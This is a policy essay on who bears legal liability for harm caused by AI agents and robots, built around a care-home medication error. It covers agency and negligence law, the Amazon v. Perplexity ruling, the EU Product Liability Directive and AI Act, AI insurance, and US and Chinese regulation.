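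In other respects, software is easier to control than an employee. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that client-server architecture can address some of agency law's concerns more strongly than the law does with people. In this design, one program makes a request and another decides whether to grant it. A nursing home can discipline a nurse only after she breaks a rule, but a pharmacy's server can refuse an AI agent's order. This helps prevent harm but doesn't compensate anyone when the server accepts a wrong order.

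Some scholars have proposed making AI agents legal persons, as companies are. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Companies, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, but each acted through human officeholders who could be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. If an agent were a legal person but had no money, Mrs Novak could sue it but would get no more compensation.

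### Risky agents without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what somebody knew or intended. If a program has no intentions, a company might escape those rules by having software do what its staff used to do. Ayres and Balkin propose treating AI programs as "risky agents without intentions" and judging them by objective standards, which courts already apply to people whose thoughts they can't know.

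One proposal includes two ways for the law to assign responsibility when an AI program causes harm. The law can presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can ignore intention and require reasonable care from the people and companies that design, maintain and use the program. In either case, people or companies pay for the harm. A company shouldn't owe a lower duty of care because it replaced a human with an AI agent, so an AI financial adviser would have to meet the same high standard of care as a human one.

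They reason that the law sometimes looks at people's actual state of mind to protect their freedom. For example, American law makes it hard for public figures to win defamation cases because speakers might otherwise censor themselves. Software has no freedom to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear.

The proposal works well for Mrs Novak's claim against the home, since a careful nurse would have noticed two doses of the same drug. It helps less with dividing the blame among the companies. Ayres and Balkin say that each company's duty depends on its role in producing the system, but a court would still have to work out what that role required.

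A reasonable-care standard can also leave the victim without compensation. In *Walters*, the defamation case against OpenAI, the court found that the company had not been negligent, partly because it had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about them.

### Who was shopping on Amazon?

It isn't always clear whose agent an AI system is. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to add an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. In November 2025, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law.

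A district court sided with Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how the assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the customer's computer communicates with Amazon, so the judges concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

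The assistant couldn't have broken the law itself, because the law applies only to people and organisations. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's view that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court had to decide whom Amazon could sue, whereas Kolt's description of AI agents as actors rather than tools concerns what they can do.

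The judges ruled only on the two anti-hacking laws and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws. Cooley notes that the result might be different if an agent had more autonomy or if its maker's servers contacted the website directly. A company could therefore become liable by moving an agent from its customers' laptops to its own servers, even if customers noticed no change.

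Treating the customer as the one who acts has a drawback too. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue customers who use the assistant. If it could, people would have to check every website's terms before sending an agent there.

On 10 September, the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity's assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then turned to contract law in an amended complaint filed on 21 September. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. By then, Amazon had begun to block Muse, Meta's assistant, for breaching the terms that Amazon's customers had accepted.

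### What counts as reasonable care?

In a negligence claim, Mrs Novak has to show that a defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused her injury. A well-known American test for reasonable care, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Leaving it out is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

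where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss.

Suppose the provider serves 500 homes and can expect one injury like Mrs Novak's a year among them, at a loss of €40,000. A check for conflicting doses would cost it €10,000 a year, so under the formula it is negligent to leave the check out. A single home has a 1 in 500 chance of such an injury each year, which makes its expected loss €80. Having a second nurse check every order would cost the home €3,000 a year, so the formula doesn't require it. But the home should have taken the minute needed to delete the old prescription. Courts treat the formula as a guide rather than a rule, and care homes have professional duties about medicines whatever the formula's result.

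Mrs Novak's main difficulty is finding out how often the agent confuses doses. Only the provider has that information, and she may not even get to see the logs of her own case.

Negligence also depends on whether a defendant could have foreseen the harm. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that agents make this test harder to apply because the user may not have fully chosen the harmful steps and the developer may not have specifically foreseen them. The paper distinguishes pure tool use, where ordinary rules on defects and warnings are enough, from collaborative planning and "autonomous drift". A home that tells its agent only to "make sure Mrs Novak has her tablets" has played little part in planning the wrong order, so her case looks most like drift.

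### A crash in Florida

Product liability depends on whether the product was defective rather than how careful the company was. But US courts often judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits and asking whether a safer design was available, which is close to a negligence test.

*Benavides v. Tesla* applied these rules to driver assistance. In April 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone and looked down for it with his foot on the accelerator. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend.

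Tesla blamed the driver, who admitted he had been distracted. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible, in Tesla's case for a defective design and inadequate warnings. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

One jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that a company can't always escape liability by telling a person to pay attention. The case also depended on data that Tesla had said it couldn't find. A specialist hired by the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer, at a cost few injured people could afford.

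### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU is making it easier to get such evidence. Its new Product Liability Directive, from 2024, replaces one from 1985 that didn't clearly cover software. Software now counts as a product, including AI systems that run on a company's servers. The main exception is free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. As Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025), manufacturers are liable for defective products regardless of fault. The injured person has to prove that:

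1. the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires;
2. they suffered a kind of loss that the directive covers;
3. the defect caused the loss.

An outsider could rarely prove the first and third points about an AI agent. The directive therefore adds access to evidence and rebuttable presumptions, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*. Once Mrs Novak has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose the evidence it has. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product broke mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link was likely, and the company then has to disprove it.

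Compensation now covers psychological harm and property damage of any amount, according to Inside Privacy, but many losses still don't count:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Death and injury, such as Mrs Novak's broken hip | A purely financial loss, such as an agent's mistaken payment |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Distress that isn't an illness |
| Damage to a private home or belongings | Damage to property used only for business |
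| Destroyed private data, such as family photos | A company's customer database |

The directive thus fits robots better than software agents. It covers the kind of harm a humanoid robot causes by falling on someone, but not the loss a company suffers when a software agent wipes its databases.

It also deals with part of the many-hands problem. Mrs Novak could claim against the provider as the agent's manufacturer, and against the maker of the model or the tool if a defect in that component made the agent defective. She could recover the full amount from any liable company, and the companies would settle their shares among themselves. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects their updates introduce. But the care home isn't a manufacturer, so she would still have to sue it under national law.

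The EU's new product liability rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, a date that Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* attributes to a correction to the text. A product already on sale stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it, which an update can do. If an agent changes every few weeks, the parties may first have to argue about which version caused the harm.

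Member states must pass their own laws by the same day, and many have been slow. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* reported the first adoption around the New Year, and Germany's government had approved a bill in December 2025. By June 2026, only about a third of the 27 countries had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive against a company, because directives bind governments, not private parties. In its *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), Wolf Theiss also expects procedures to differ between countries.

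In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with claims like the one against the home by making it easier to prove that somebody's fault had led an AI system to cause harm. It would also have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The AI Act is not a substitute because it gives individuals no right to sue, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out.

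### Can insurers price it?

Someone who wins a case may still recover little if the company can't pay. Most businesses have liability insurance, and many older policies don't mention AI, so a business can argue that they cover it. Some insurers have started to exclude it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has written optional exclusions for generative AI that came into use in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for AI in some of its professional and management policies. Even an exclusion limited to generative AI might apply to the care home's agent, because its orders come from a model that generates text.

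Other insurers offer policies that cover AI systems. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, audits agents against its own safety standard before insuring them.

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but they have few for AI agents, and a model's error rate can change with the next update. The larger problem is that many customers may depend on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 care homes, each with a 1% chance a year of a €50,000 claim. It can expect about 100 claims a year, or €5 million. If the claims are independent, the total will almost always be between €3.5 million and €6.5 million. If instead there is a 1% chance a year that one faulty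 update causes a claim at every home, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and €500 million in a bad one. The average is still €5 million, but the insurer must hold far more money in reserve, so it will charge more or limit the cover.

### Strict liability and useful systems

Under full strict liability, Mrs Novak would only have to show that the agent's order caused her fall, without having to find a defect or a careless decision. The law has long applied this rule to people who keep wild animals or use explosives.

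The liability rule also affects how widely a provider uses its system. Under negligence, a provider that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, however many orders its agent places. Strict liability makes it pay for those accidents too, so it has a reason to keep the agent away from tasks where the risk outweighs the benefit.

Critics object that strict liability would drive useful systems off the market. An agent might earn its provider €20,000 a year, give homes and residents another €100,000 in benefits, and cause €30,000 of harm despite reasonable care. If the provider had to pay for that harm, it would lose €10,000 a year and might withdraw the agent, even though the agent does far more good than harm. The provider could instead raise its prices by €30,000, which the homes should accept if they receive most of the benefit. The objection is therefore strongest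 when the people who benefit don't pay for the agent, or when nobody will insure the risk at a reasonable price.

What the system replaces also matters. If a robotaxi company had to pay for every injury while human drivers paid only when they were careless, the law would favour human drivers even where robotaxis are safer. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the same rule to both. Germany already makes the keepers of ordinary cars liable without fault for most injuries.

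Strict liability makes the most sense for physical injuries to people who didn't choose the system. Mrs Novak couldn't test the agent, negotiate its price or refuse it. Two companies whose agents trade with each other need strict liability less, because they can divide the risk in a contract.

The injured person would also benefit from having one party to claim from. Under a British law of 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car has to compensate the people the car injures and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. This leaves insurers and companies to settle which of them was responsible. Nuclear law in many countries goes further by making the plant's operator alone liable, even without fault, usually up to a fixed limit, and requiring it to carry insurance. A similar limit might make insurers more willing to cover AI agents that order medicine, but somebody else would have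 to bear the losses above it.

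## Do existing laws fit each stage?

Liability law determines who pays after an AI system hurts someone. Regulation sets duties beforehand, and the EU's AI Act is the best-known attempt to regulate AI as a whole. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT, and it entered into force in August 2024, before agents were in wide use.

### Where agents fit in the AI Act

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents and, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, doesn't need one. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has an interface, which makes it an AI system, so the rules for both models and systems apply. The Act defines an AI system partly by outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments", a description that fits tool calls as well as essays. The Commission calls its thinking on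 agents "only preliminary" and has invited bids for work on testing agents' safety and security.

Four sets of rules can apply to an agent:

- **Bans.** Nobody may sell or use a system that causes significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities.
- **Transparency.** An agent that talks to people or generates content falls under Article 50.
- **Model duties.** Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A model's autonomy and its use of tools can help put it in this group.
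- **High-risk duties.** These apply only to certain products and uses.

The Act's duties for AI models address agents more directly than the rest of the Act does. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the voluntary code of practice for these duties calls for testing models with tools, as part of larger systems. Developers who follow the code must always consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These risks don't include mistakes such as an agent ordering the wrong tablets.

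### When an agent counts as high-risk

The EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. The second is when the provider intends the system for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including hiring, education, essential services and justice.

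Neither test depends on whether the system acts. Software that ranks applicants for a nursing job at Mrs Novak's care home is normally high-risk, even though a manager reads the ranking. The agent that orders her tablets does not appear to fall under any listed use. It could still be high-risk as a medical device that needs outside assessment, but a provider that sells it as stock-ordering software may well avoid that classification.

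A general-purpose agent is harder to classify because it has no single use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, base classification on everything the provider tells its customers. If the provider presents the agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent counts as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertisements show the agent screening job applicants. But WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026) points out that misuse doesn't become part of the agent's intended purpose just because it was foreseeable.

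Companies can't avoid the high-risk rules by dividing a high-risk job among several agents, since the draft guidelines treat the combination as one system. They can't avoid them by adding a human reviewer either, though the law firm Freshfields notes that human involvement can support a claim that a system does only limited or preparatory work, which may exempt it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

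The deployer can also make an agent high-risk. Suppose the home buys a general office agent whose provider has ruled out recruitment, then uses it to rank job applicants. The home legally becomes the provider and takes on a provider's duties. The original provider would normally have to help by sharing technical documents, disclosing known weaknesses and giving access for testing. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it owes no such help if it clearly specified that customers shouldn't adapt the agent for high-risk uses. The home would then have the duties without the information it needs to meet them. The rule may deter some careless uses, but many care homes won't know it exists.

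### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state".

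The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. In most such cases, two people have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 "naively" assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and can stop or reverse what it does. That assumption fails for a tablet Mrs Novak has already swallowed, or for a humanoid robot halfway up a staircase. But Article 14 requires providers to design for oversight, so a provider that can't make an action reversible could delay it, limit it or leave the tool out. Because the Act requires oversight only "as appropriate and proportionate", providers and regulators may disagree about when such measures are required.

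Deployers have lighter duties. They must assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if it becomes dangerous. They must also follow the provider's instructions, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this clearly requires them to set up a complex oversight arrangement. A provider could therefore build a good approval screen that the care home never properly staffs.

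### Content first, high-risk systems later

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The July 2026 amendments postponed them by 16 months for listed uses and by a year for AI in products:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, including on harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 on transparency |
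| 2 December 2026 | The ban on nudifiers, and the duty to mark output from older generators |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems in listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the transparency rules in August. A company can now be fined if its chatbot doesn't disclose that it is an AI. But until December 2027, a company won't breach the Act's high-risk rules if it lets an agent reject job applicants without any of the oversight in Article 14.

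Existing laws still constrain that company. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Discrimination law also applies to the agent's choices. Developers of the most capable models have duties now too, so the delay leaves the largest gap in the rules for companies that connect a model to tools and deploy the agent.

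The delay happened mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Companies had good reason to complain, because following a standard is the easiest way to show compliance. But many more people will be using agents by the end of 2027, and a high-risk system on the market before the cut-off date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. It isn't clear whether replacing an agent's underlying model counts as such a change.

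Regulators may also be short of staff even when the duties do apply. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the Commission's AI Office had 125 staff in six units in late 2025. It offered senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000 a year, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute. The amendments nevertheless gave the office more work. It now supervises most agents whose model and system come from the same corporate group, while national authorities supervise most others. In the care home's case, the AI Office would oversee the model and a national authority would oversee the agent built on it.

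### Robots move to the Machinery Regulation

For robots, the EU has gone back to an older kind of law, updating rules from 2006 with the Machinery Regulation. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers many kinds of robots, but not road vehicles or aerial drones. It deals with matters such as materials, emergency stops and the danger of getting trapped, and some machines need an outside assessment before sale.

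A robot with high-risk AI would originally have come under both this regulation and the AI Act. Perlo and colleagues found the overlap confusing. For example, this regulation required manufacturers to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, while the AI Act required logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months.

The July amendments ended the double regime. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German body for workplace safety and standards, explains that the AI requirements for machinery will be only in the Machinery Regulation, a change that was long contentious. The Commission has to add them to that regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online guide to the amendments, lists the design requirements it must transfer, including human oversight, and the duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.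 The new requirements should apply by 2 August 2028. The lawyers Ahmadi and Haas (2026) advise manufacturers to assess AI risks against current technical knowledge in the meantime, even without finished standards.

The list doesn't include the AI Act's article on deployers. The duties of a warehouse that runs robots will therefore come mainly from workplace safety law, as they do with forklifts. This division is reasonable because labour inspectors already visit warehouses. It suits a private home less well, because no inspector visits and the owner isn't an employer.

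Products such as medical devices, toys and lifts remain subject to both the AI Act and their own product laws. But the Commission can exempt them from AI Act requirements where those laws already have similar ones, according to CADE Project's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026).

The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps decide whether AI in a product is high-risk. The European Union's recitals explaining the new rules limit a "safety function" to one the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Helping the user, adding convenience and improving performance don't count. On this reading, software that stops a robot arm when somebody comes near has a safety function. A model that decides where to put a phone when there is a bowl of water on the table probably doesn't, although failures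 of semantic safety begin with such decisions. The original Act also counted components whose failure endangers people, so coverage will depend largely on how authorities interpret the new definition.

### A fixed product and a changing risk

Gardhouse and colleagues think the AI Act has a deeper problem than its timetable, which is that it regulates artefacts, meaning particular models or systems that a company assesses for a stated purpose before sale. An agent's risk depends on its tools, permissions and surroundings, which can all change after the sale, so the risk can rise while the legal duties stay the same.

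Suppose the care home's agent can at first only read medication records, and the home later lets it order medication for every resident. The provider, the model and the stated purpose ("help with medication") stay the same. If the agent didn't count as high-risk before the change, it probably doesn't afterward.

The Act's duties rest on the same assumption. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which an engineer can measure for a system that recognises road signs. But an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance need, fairness and local priorities, and there may be no single correct answer. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life, but only risks they can reasonably reduce through design or by providing technical information. A company that makes only the tools an agent uses may be neither a model provider nor a system provider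 under the Act, in which case its duties come mostly from contracts.

The Act is less rigid than this criticism suggests. A deployer that gives a system a high-risk purpose takes on new duties, and so does a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system. The draft guidelines also address agents in combination instead of separately. These provisions help when an agent's purpose changes or when it was already high-risk, but they do little about an ordinary agent that gets more power to do the same job.

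Robot arms raise the same problem. An arm is harmless or dangerous depending on what someone attaches to it and where they put it, which is why ISO 10218 has a separate part for the finished installation. A similar rule for agents would require the company that connects the tools to assess the combination, and to reassess it when adding a tool that can change something. For a care home with no technical staff, the agent's provider might have to do this as part of the service.

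Gardhouse and colleagues, who make one of the sharpest criticisms of the AI Act, propose a different shift. They want regulators to look at the tools and permissions that shape an agent's behaviour, and to make more use of contract law, tort law and financial regulation, which predate the Act and already govern many of the places where agents work.

### What the rules for robots cover

Perlo and colleagues compared 12 risks of embodied AI with policies in the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom. Few of these policies deal with general-purpose robots, so they rated the rules for three related technologies. In this condensed version of their table, "some" means that they found full or partial coverage, and "little" means a significant lack of it:

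| Risk | Classic robots | Autonomous vehicles | Software agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate harm and accidents | Some | Some | Some |
| Loss of privacy | Some | Some | Some |
| Misinformation | Some | Little | Some |
| Bias, unclear liability, lack of trust | Some | Some | Some |
| Lost jobs, inequality, concentrated power | Little | Little | Little |
| Unhealthy attachment, wider social change | Little | Little | Little |

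The ratings are the researchers' own judgements from 2025, before the EU amended its rules, and a law may have little effect if nobody enforces it. Still, the rows with the least legal coverage are almost the same for software agents as for machines, so having a physical body can't explain those gaps. A robot safety law wouldn't fill them, so employment, tax and competition law would have to fill most of them.

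Laws that provide "some" coverage can also fit poorly. Perlo and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect consumer-safety laboratories, which test things like materials and locks, to judge a robot that can enter homes and decide what to do there. They call for new certification processes, better tests and clearer rules on monitoring robots after sale. It is also unsettled which regulator would be responsible for a household robot.

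The GDPR has a similar problem. It gives people a right to ask for human intervention in many automated decisions. That right is useful when a bank's software refuses a loan, but a person blocked by a security robot can't wait for an appeal.

Drone law shows that lawmakers can sometimes adapt older rules. The EU distinguishes drones flown by a remote pilot, automatic drones that follow a planned route and autonomous drones that choose their own route. All three need a remote pilot who is responsible for the flight, and pilots of autonomous drones must pass tests of knowledge and skill. The rule gives investigators someone to question, but one pilot could not realistically watch a thousand drones.

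Liu reaches a similar conclusion about the gaps by comparing the EU's laws with robot standards, management standards, and American and Chinese frameworks. Liu found that rules exist but don't match one another. None requires companies to report regularly where they use such robots and which tasks the robots take over from people.

### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, and its work on agents has concentrated on voluntary standards. In February 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards agency NIST, started an initiative on agents that covers security, identity and ways for agents to work together. In March, it published a report on the difficulty of monitoring AI systems after deployment. Voluntary standards could settle practical questions, such as how a pharmacy recognises a care home's agent, but no company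 has to adopt them.

The White House has sought voluntary commitments from the largest companies. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until those standards exist, it is hard to know what the auditors will check.

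California and New York have gone further by passing binding laws on developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish how they handle catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

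These laws avoid the EU's difficulty of classifying each agent by its use, because the duties depend mostly on who made the model. But they leave out most everyday harm. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A care home's wrong order falls far below that threshold. Gardhouse and colleagues add that a small company can also build or deploy a very capable agent.

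A patchwork of older American laws covers robots. Federal workplace regulators have no specific standard for robots and rely on general duties and voluntary standards. States control driverless vehicles through permits, and consumer product law covers household machines.

### China

China regulated generated content early. Its rules for public generative AI services took effect in August 2023. Its labeling rules took effect in September 2025, about a year before the EU's applied. They require providers to put visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden marks in the file data.

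Chinese authorities have also tried to limit where agents run. In March 2026, according to press reports, they warned state agencies and state-owned companies, including large banks, against installing the open-source agent OpenClaw on office computers. A restriction like this applies to the deployer and the place of use. It can take effect in days and doesn't require anyone to classify the model, but it doesn't help a private user whose agent empties a bank account.

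China is relying on technical standards for robots. Liu reports that the country's 2026 national standard system for humanoid robots and embodied AI sets priorities in six areas. China has good reason to care about these standards, since it installed 295,045 new industrial robots in 2024, 54% of the world total. Common standards can make robots safer and help manufacturers sell parts that work together.

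### Agents, uses or developers?

Governments disagree about whether AI rules should apply to agents as such, to individual sectors and uses, or to the developers of the most powerful models.

People who want rules for agents can point out that one agent may read an email, compare prices, sign a contract and send money within a minute, and that no sector regulator sees the whole sequence. Every agent that can change things also raises some of the same questions: who it works for, what it may do, what it did and how to stop it. A law could require an identity, a log and a way to withdraw permission, whatever the agent's job. Singapore's voluntary framework already recommends much of this.

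Agents are hard to define, and the Commission itself observes that people use the term inconsistently. A broad definition would include a program that books meeting rooms, while a narrow one would encourage companies to avoid the law by calling their agents "workflows". A law could instead apply to any AI system that chooses its own steps and has permission to spend money, delete data or bind someone to a contract. Some cases would still be hard to classify, but the duty would depend on the powers that make an agent dangerous.

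One argument for regulating by sector and use is that existing law already covers much of what AI systems do. Fraud law applies to scams that use a cloned voice. A broker must block an oversized order whether a trader or a language model wrote it, and a care home must give its residents the right medicine however it places the order. Technology-neutral rules like these don't go out of date when a new kind of system appears. The AI Act shows the danger of writing rules for AI specifically, since lawmakers had to add general-purpose models late in the negotiations and then postpone other parts before they applied. Sector regulators also know what a dangerous order of morphine or shares looks like, which an AI regulator may not.

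This is a strong argument for most individual harms, but a law can cover a harm without doing much to prevent it. Negligence law helps Mrs Novak only after she has broken her hip, and only if she can get the evidence. By contrast, a specific rule requires brokers to check orders in advance. Many fields where agents work have no such rule and no regulator looking for the problem. Existing law also barely addresses thousands of agents that share a fault, or a companion that harms someone without breaching any clear duty.

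Supporters of duties on frontier developers point to those shared faults and to models' dangerous abilities. If a model can break into company networks, a pharmacy regulator can't do anything about it, and the deployer may be the one who wants to misuse it. The developer can test the model before release and limit who gets access. There are few frontier developers, so a small team of expert inspectors could cover them all, while no government could inspect every business that uses an agent.

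Developers don't control how a care home sets up its agent. A weak model with access to a live database can do more damage than a strong one that can only search the web. Limits on access do little once a developer has published the weights.

The proposals compete for political attention and staff more than they contradict each other. Sector rules suit the example of the wrong tablets, and developer duties suit the example of the network break-in. The argument for rules on agents is strongest where an agent crosses from one sector to another, or holds real permissions where no sector regulator has oversight. Lawmakers could start with those situations without writing a new code for everything an agent does.

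### The rules at each stage

The table uses EU law as the main example:

| Stage | Main harm | Point of control | Leading instrument | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Deception, sexual deepfakes, bad advice | The provider's filters, and the moment when content reaches people | Article 50 and the ban on nudifiers, both in force | Harm to people who already know they are dealing with AI, and operators outside the EU |
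| AI agents | Wrong or unauthorised actions through real accounts | Tools, permissions and checks before an action takes effect | Sector rules now; high-risk duties for listed uses from December 2027 | Agents outside the listed uses, and deployers that add tools later |
| Embodied AI | Physical injury | Limits on force, speed, place and task | The Machinery Regulation from January 2027; vehicle law and permits on roads | Semantic safety, open-ended tasks in homes, and effects on jobs |
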